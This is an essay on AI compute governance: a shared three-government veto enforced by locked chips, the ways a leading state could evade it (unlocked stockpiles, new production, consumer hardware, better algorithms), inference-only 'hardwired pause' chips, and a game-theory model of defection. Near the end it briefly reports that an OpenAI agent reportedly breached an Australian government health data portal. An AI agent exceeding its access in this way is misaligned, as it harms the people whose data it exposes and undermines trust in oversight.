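AISI doesn't present these trends as predictions, and its longest task in that series takes a human expert only 12 hours, so we can't tell from them when AI will defeat a particular lock. Still, a lock that withstands today's best model in a test may face a much better model before its chips wear out.

Forecasts of specific results have also been poor. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved it in every completed run. B and C should therefore be wary of any promise that a lock will last a given number of years.

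B and C might not need the lock to last that long. It only has to hold until A has given them something A can't take back. They could approve each large run only after A had handed over the model from the previous one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state could share a model on other states' flexHEG chips without being able to withdraw it later, and that those states could use it privately. But if the chips that run the shared model need A's signature to keep working, A can still take the model away by refusing to sign. B and C would need permanent permission to run that model.

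Sharing would also make the lock harder to break secretly. With a copy of A's latest model, B and C could search for the same flaws as A and repair them before the next chips were made. A could still keep a better version, and small differences can matter. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first. If A stopped sharing, the gap would grow, and A would be more likely to find a flaw that B and C couldn't.

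Once A's existing models meet its needs, even a perfect lock on training gives B and C no leverage. B and C therefore have the most to gain from insisting on a transfer before the first large run, while A still needs their signatures and has had the least time to study the lock.

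## Could a leader do without the locked chips?

A could do the run without breaking the lock if it found 100,000 chips that never had one. It could use chips sold before the agreement, have new ones made without the lock, or collect consumer graphics cards. It could also wait for better algorithms to reduce the number of chips it needs. In each case, B and C would have no veto over the run, even if the lock worked perfectly.

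### Chips sold before the agreement

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The training run in the example needs 0.7% of that.

Most of these chips have well-known owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A registry could therefore cover most of the chips with the records of a few companies. But all five owners are American. If A is the United States, it starts with most of the world's unlocked chips, and the veto has little effect until A agrees to register them and give them up.

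The rest are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a specific company into 1.12 million in Chinese hands and 3.36 million with other owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as A needs.

B and C can't simply wait for the old chips to wear out, because most of them are new. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At 2.5-fold growth, chips less than two years old make up

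1 − 1/2.5² = 84%

of the total. A could also prepare for the agreement by buying more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let foreigners track the ones in military data centres.

### How new chips dilute the lock

Now suppose that A, B and C somehow put a lock on every existing chip, but the chipmakers sell only unlocked ones from then on. If the total computing power doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. The locked chips are then 2^(−T/D) of the total, and the unlocked share is

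1 − 2^(−T/D)

Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles about every nine months. With D = 9, half of all computing power is unlocked after nine months, three quarters after 18 months and 94% after three years. Epoch AI's figure is for new sales, and the total stock may grow a little faster or slower, but this hardly changes the result. If the stock took a year to double, 87.5% would still be unlocked after three years.

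The unlocked share of the world's computing power is proportional to the fraction of new chips made without the lock. If A secretly had a fifth of new production made without it, 19% of the world's computing power would be unlocked after three years.

The same growth helps B and C if they can get the lock into all new chips. The old unlocked chips then fall to half of the total after nine months and to 6% after three years. This would greatly reduce what A could gain in a long race by keeping its old chips. It wouldn't stop a particular run, however, because that 6% is still the original 15 million H100-equivalents, minus any that have failed. That is enough to do 150 runs like the one in the example at the same time.

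A small amount of unlocked production would also be enough. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships 100,000 in less than five days. The factory inspections described earlier therefore have to cover every maker of advanced AI chips, including those that have never made locked chips.

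### Who could make them

A would have trouble making unlocked chips alone, because a few companies in different countries control the main steps.

| Step | Main companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
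| Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

An EUV machine is hard to buy or move in secret. *AI breakout time*, a forum post on enforcing a pause in AI development, puts the price of one at about $400 million. ASML ships each machine in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

China has tried hardest to build a complete supply chain of its own. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) estimated that if China got no AI chips through exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip would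 reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

These bottlenecks would restrain China much more than the United States, which has already used them against China with its allies' help. If A is the United States, the restraint depends on whether the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea would refuse to supply it. They might if they shared a key as bloc B, but it is doubtful that close allies that depend on American protection would enforce a lock on American chips. Fithian thinks suppliers could slow a determined superpower down a lot, though forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree to.

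If its suppliers refused, A would have to replace them. Barnett points out that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Suppose A did it in only four years and matched the world's present output. If everyone else's production had kept doubling every nine months, it would be 40 times as large by then, and A's new factories would add only 2.5% to it. A would have far less total computing power than the rest of the world, but still far more than it needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

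Advanced AI might shorten the delay by improving designs, adjusting the machines or finding substitutes for parts that A can't buy. But someone would still have to build the factories and polish the mirrors. A silicon wafer also takes weeks or months to go through production, so even a brilliant AI would have to wait that long for the result of each full test. Barnett thinks the idea of a new way to make AI chips without huge factories is speculative, and that one is unlikely to arrive soon.

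A could also accept worse chips. *How to Catch a GPU* says that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, but that building one will become feasible as dangerous models need less computation. Even then, the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

### Consumer hardware

Gaming graphics cards can do the same arithmetic as AI chips. If one card did a tenth of the work of an H100 (an illustrative figure), A would need a million of them to replace its 100,000 chips. It would then have to connect them, either in large buildings that inspectors could find or over the internet, which is far slower than the links in a data centre.

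This is a poor choice for a government that can hide proper AI chips, but training methods that need little communication are making it more practical. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have and asking internet providers to look for the traffic that scattered training would produce. If algorithms keep improving, he expects that controlling AI through chips will stop being feasible at some point, for instance once a single consumer card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

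### Methods that need less computation

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take

10²⁶ / 3³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in three years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the model will take 10²⁶ / 6³ = 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A could then train today's frontier model on locked chips without asking anyone, since the run would be far below the limit.

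Hiding the run on unlocked chips would also become much easier. The table uses the same speed as the earlier examples, and the site descriptions come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | How easy it is to find | Time to train the model today | After three years of threefold gains | After three years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 29 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
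| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment usually visible to satellites | 289 days | 11 days | 32 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 107 days | 13 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container | 79 years | 3 years | 134 days |

The evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres comes from a single open study. Its classifier found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, though a government may hinder them by disguising its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

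Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. Barnett cites estimates between threefold and sixtyfold a year. After three years at sixtyfold, one H100 could train today's frontier model in two weeks, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last. All these estimates come from a period when developers were free to run large experiments. Progress might slow if developers needed three signatures for each experiment, or speed up if AI took over much of the research.

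Followers also make some of their progress by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If A trained its best models in secret, B and C would lose this help as well as their veto.

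The three governments could lower the limit every year, but A might refuse to sign the change. They could avoid this by writing a schedule of lower limits into the first ruleset, but they would have to guess the rate of gains. If they planned for threefold gains a year and got sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

A lower limit would also affect many more people. The closed group of 1,000 chips that earlier seemed safe to leave alone would pass 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 107 days, so many universities and small companies would need permission too. Four of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set absolute training limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Threefold annual gains would cover that thousandfold difference in a little over six years.

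Barnett therefore thinks that governments would also have to restrict AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be possible because fairly few people can advance the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review the code of training runs and using classifiers to look for forbidden research in requests to AI models. These checks work only on monitored chips, so A could still develop a better algorithm in a secret data centre and use it there.

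A could also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much computation as a small training run. A limit on training doesn't cover it, and Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A can also spread this work over many small sites. Barnett points out that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. A modest number of unlocked chips could therefore keep A's AI researchers working even if B and C stopped all the locked ones.

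### Registering and retiring the old chips

B and C would have the most leverage over the old chips before they let A buy new ones. The blocs could agree that an owner receives locked chips only after handing in unlocked ones for destruction. This would work best while computing power was growing quickly, because an owner who refused would soon fall behind. If A controlled the supply of new chips, though, B and C would have no chips to withhold.

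Finding the chips may be easier than finding most contraband. Fithian argues that they leave long paper trails because they are so expensive. For example, an American company that buys $10 million worth of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to reduce its tax bill. The argument is strong for companies but weak for A's own government, which doesn't pay tax and can classify its purchases.

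For new chips, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for factory construction, controlling the supply of machines and materials, inspecting production, and verifiably shutting factories down. *Article VI*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains part of a draft treaty and recommends stricter limits on chipmaking machines than on chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a state that built a complete supply chain under the treaty could withdraw and keep making chips for much longer.

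The blocs could therefore divide the supply chain so that none of them could make AI chips alone. Bloc A might design the chips, bloc B might make the lithography machines, and bloc C might make the memory. If bloc A left the agreement, it would soon run short of new chips, even if it had broken the locks on all the chips it already had.

Each step of chip production would have to stay in one bloc. If all three blocs had factories for every step, as governments worried about their security might prefer, any of them could leave and continue alone, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch. Dividing the supply chain would also give each bloc a second veto, since C could stop everyone's supply by withholding memory. Withholding memory would take effect more slowly than refusing a signature, because existing chips would keep working, and A could prepare by stockpiling memory.

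### A pause built into the chips

A proposal from October 2026 would get rid of most chips that need a lock. Under the "hardwired pause", makers would switch from producing chips that can train frontier models to producing chips that can only run finished ones. More than two dozen researchers published the plan as a working paper, and three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised it in Mint. They think the pause could last a decade or more if training efficiency doesn't improve too fast.

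The simplest inference-only chip has a model's weights built into its circuits. Training changes the weights, so this chip can't do it. The start-up Taalas has made one, the HC1, which contains a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the HC1 runs this model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central's *Hardwired* described the chip. The chip's owner can still adjust the model's behaviour by loading small add-ons.

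Such chips are a risky purchase today because a better model may appear within months. A pause on new models would make the chips more attractive.

Other inference-only chips could run any approved model but would lack some of the operations that training needs. These chips are harder to get right. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart warn that owners could probably adapt some of today's specialised inference chips for training without much effort. They estimate that making suitable chips would take one to four years.

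The great advantage of inference-only chips over locked ones is that A gains much less by breaking into them. If A's AI finds a flaw in a locked chip, A can use it to train frontier models. An inference-only chip lacks the circuits for efficient training, even if A defeats its controls.

Existing chips would remain a problem until new ones replaced them. The plan is to register nearly all of the old chips and check that they aren't being used for training. Fithian thinks this is manageable because a violation would have to be enormous. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

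That argument gets weaker every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years and two in ten, running for the same number of months. Even a model that needed ten times as much computation as Astra would take only 17 chips by then. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. A ten-year pause would therefore work only if algorithms improved much more slowly or almost no chips were missing.

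Holliday argues that inference-only chips would also prevent AI from improving itself by training its successors. But AIs running on those chips could still research better algorithms, which A could then use on a small hidden stock of old chips.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a strong objection to a pause by one side, but a weaker one to the hardwired pause, in which the United States and China would each stop only as long as they could verify that the other had stopped. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely, apply to both kinds of pause.

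The drawback for B and C is that A would keep its existing lead and no longer need their signatures for anything, though the pause would stop it from pulling further ahead through training. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday themselves warn that the developers of existing frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. B and C would have to secure a share of those models before the pause began.

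The plan would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. A shared veto would suit these preserves because the blocs would have to seal and inspect only the chips at a few known sites, instead of millions of chips around the world, and because B and C would again have something to veto.

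## Would states accept the lock and keep to it?

A has to accept the arrangement first and then keep preferring it to a race, whether the blocs lock every chip or only those at a few shared sites. Aarne and Petrie study the second condition with a simple game between two blocs, in which each either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. When one discovers the other has cheated, it drops the agreement too, and both race.

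The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each bloc of an agreement that both keep. It is set at 1, and the other values are measured against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
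- P(W|D) is the probability that a bloc wins if it is the first to break the agreement and no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A bloc therefore does better to stay as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Dividing 1 by 1.5 × 0.9 gives 0.74, so leaving is worthwhile only for a bloc with more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

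| Value of winning | Threshold at 5% risk of catastrophe | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Both inputs are rough. The 1.5 is a compromise between two kinds of state. Winning is worth about 1 to states that care only about keeping their position, and between 2 and 10 to states that want as much territory and wealth as they can get. The 10% starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure to 10% because they are considering a race without coordination and because they also count lesser catastrophes. But the model depends on how high the leaders of A and B think the risk is, which may differ from what researchers believe.

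If the risk is high enough, even certain victory isn't worth a race. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition above gives

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U(W), which is right only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 1.5, their formula gives 67% instead of the correct 33%, which makes the agreement look weaker than it is. If winning is worth 4, it gives 25% instead of 75%, which is the more dangerous error. In that case, their formula implies that no bloc would ever leave at a 30% risk, but the table shows that any bloc with more than a 36% chance of winning would.

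### A leader that pulls further ahead

Suppose A signs when its chance of winning a race is 0.6. In the main example, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so A stays. Over the next few years its chance rises to 0.9, perhaps because its engineers have found a flaw in the lock or its researchers have found better algorithms. Leaving is now worth 1.215, so A leaves. A may have signed in good faith, but as in Fearon's model, it had no way to commit itself to staying once it became stronger.

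Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. There is room for such a deal because the agreement is worth 2 to the two blocs together, while a race is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. If they can divide the value freely, B can raise A's share to 1.3 and keep 0.7, far more than the 0.135 it could expect from a race. But B would then be making concessions to keep A in the agreement, when the purpose of the veto was to make A share.

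They also think joining could still suit a leader with an 80% chance of winning, but only if it considers catastrophe more likely than their main example assumes. If winning is worth 1.5, the leader has to put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, or above 26% if its chance of winning is 90%.

The model gives both blocs the same chance of winning, the same prize and the same estimate of the risk. In reality these differ between the blocs, and the agreement lasts only if staying is better for both. A's 0.9 chance of winning is enough to end it, however poor B's chances are. The blocs may also disagree about the odds, and if each believes it would win 80% of the time by moving first, both will want to leave.

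Counting a loss as zero makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.4, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.65, because a state that tries and fails loses less.

A large lead might also make the race safer, since the leader would have time to take precautions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a close race but 10% when A is far ahead. With a 90% chance of winning, leaving is worth 0.95 at the higher risk and 1.22 at the lower one. Aarne and Petrie mention this omission but don't think it matters much for the cases that interest them most. It matters a lot for a shared veto, because the veto has to restrain the state whose lead is growing.

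### Verification alone or a binding lock

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than binding rules. If B and C have no locks of their own to remove, they can respond to cheating sooner, which keeps A's chance of winning close to 0.5.

If an agreement that relies on verification breaks down, every chip is immediately available for forbidden work, so a race could start very suddenly. In the model, fear of this helps keep states in the agreement. If a sudden collapse raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 25%, A would need an 89% chance of winning before leaving was worthwhile.

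But the estimate of 0.5 assumes that the two sides start level, and a shared veto is meant for a case where one is ahead. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would win 80% of the time even if B responded at once. Under verification, A can leave by announcing it, and in the main example it does. Under a lock, A might win 90% of the time if it left, but it can leave only by breaking or replacing the chips. If A has a one in four chance of doing this while the agreement matters, the lock holds three times out of four, whereas verification always fails.

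When two blocs start out equal, the comparison favours verification. Bloc A has no reason to leave the agreement if its chance of winning is 55%, but it has good reason to exploit a flaw in the lock that would raise that chance to 85%.

The lock also does better if a few hours of forbidden work could be decisive, or if freeing each chip takes slow physical work. It also gives B and C a milder response to small violations. In the model, any cheating that B detects ends the agreement. With a veto, B could instead refuse to sign A's next run until A had explained a hidden data centre and, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, accepted more intrusive inspections for a while.

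### What a leader would give up

A leader could offer less than a veto. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a balance-of-power guarantee, which limits the leader's advantage, from a sovereignty guarantee, which only assures other states that the leader's AI won't threaten their security. For example, A could promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to vastly prefer sovereignty guarantees, which let them keep most of the gains from AI.

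B and C couldn't easily check whether A was keeping to a balance-of-power guarantee. Inspectors can look for known threats, such as advanced missile defences, but AI might find a way nobody has thought of to defeat a nuclear deterrent. To rule this out, inspectors would have to monitor A's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for a guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

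The United States has so far refused to limit its lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about cooperation with China in general, but a shared veto would require much more than the openness he rejected.

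Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, a Chinese veto over American training runs would weaken that defence. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. If he meant this literally, he values winning at much more than 1.5.

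China may not want to freeze the race either. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If both governments are confident of winning, neither has much reason to sign.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At the September summit, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, apparently referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

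After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes and not to let AI take major military action autonomously. He also said this wouldn't affect competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

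Neither account includes a limit on training. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved. Trump said after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to report to each other. A shared veto would need that kind of cooperation for every large training run. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

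### Whose lock a lagging state would trust

China would gain much from a veto over American training runs, but it has little reason to trust an American lock on the chips it uses. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

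Reber's statement against kill switches followed within days. He argued that attackers would target such features, and that central control would be especially risky in chips used for healthcare, aviation and autonomous vehicles. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to build official access into encrypted communications, which failed because of serious security flaws, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*.

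The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because Clipper let the government read people's messages, while a key-holder could stop a training run without seeing the data. Reber's point about attackers still applies, since a flaw in the lock could let someone disable a very large number of chips at once. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, who would be unlikely to want chips that Washington could switch off.

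China can protect itself by relying less on foreign chips. Chandy Ye, a lawyer who practises in Hong Kong and mainland China, told AFP that the authorities had been steering Chinese technology companies away from Nvidia's H200 since January 2026 (tv3.lt, *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*). Chips made in China could still carry a shared lock if China helped to design it.

Joint design could reduce the fear of hidden back doors, but it would not reduce the power that the lock openly gives other governments, including the power to delay renewals. China would want something in return for accepting that power, most obviously access to the chips that American export controls now deny it. Aarne and Petrie think binding rules could give more states access to AI and some say over its development, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction.

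### Chip-security laws in the United States

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Act and two other export-control measures cleared the last obstacle to joining the final version of the annual defence bill in early December 2026. The Act wasn't yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

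The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government a year to impose this requirement and lists periodic on-site audits as one possible method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an audit they knew about. Chips could also send signals that reveal their location.

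The industry has given different answers in public and in private about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Shortly before Congress questioned its chief executive in December, Nvidia announced that certain foreign cloud providers would have to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

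Under the Act, the American government could find a diverted chip but couldn't disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such chips would be much closer to the hardware a shared veto needs, and the law would give manufacturers a reason to build and test them. But if the American government alone issued the licences, it would have an off-switch for other countries' chips. Chinese officials would then have better grounds for suspicion than they had in 2025, and might be less willing to accept a shared version later.

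### What smaller states fear

Many states already depend on decisions made in Washington. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. The dispute that followed was about remote access (using a chip over the internet), not remote control, and the rule gives nobody a way to switch a chip off.

Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They also need one to supply any data centre anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Nvidia then paused orders from data-centre operators in the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports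 that existing operators with large Chinese customers had 90 days to apply for a licence, but one cloud executive complained that nobody knew how.

A data centre in Malaysia that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones. If those chips needed a new licence every month, a quarrel between the three key-holders could stop them too, and Malaysia would have no key of its own. A permission check that applied only to very large training runs would threaten smaller states much less, since few of them have enough chips for such a run.

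Smaller states also have a reason to want the leader restrained. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A country that can be harmed by foreign AI but has no say in its development may prefer three foreign governments that each hold a veto to one that faces no restraint. It would still have to trust at least one of the three to use its veto on the smaller country's behalf.

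### What users fear

Users have reason to fear their own government as well as foreign ones. If every chip needs a separate operating licence, officials can refuse one to a company they dislike, or to a newspaper that runs its own AI model. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock that is harder to abuse this way. A chip works only if it is close enough to an approved server, so the server's owner can decide where chips may run but can't block one customer while allowing others in the same place.

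Verification gives governments less new power than a lock would, because the chip cannot block its owner's work. In Aarne and Petrie's design, owners also know what they are being asked to verify and can refuse. A government could still punish them for refusing, but it would have to do so openly, through laws or officials, and courts might be able to review the punishment.

Aarne and Petrie would keep locks out of personal devices and limit any agreement to real threats to international security. States could write these limits into national laws or even constitutions. Requiring all three blocs to approve a rule would also stop one government from using the lock for its own political ends. But the requirement wouldn't protect users from a rule that all three governments wanted, such as a ban on models that help people avoid surveillance.

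Aarne and Petrie reply that major governments are unlikely to build anything like this unless they think AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology. In that case they would want some form of oversight anyway, and a shared system could be more private and more open to scrutiny than one each government ran alone. This answer is reasonable as long as the fear lasts. But if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, the locks would still be in the chips, and governments might by then have found other uses for them.
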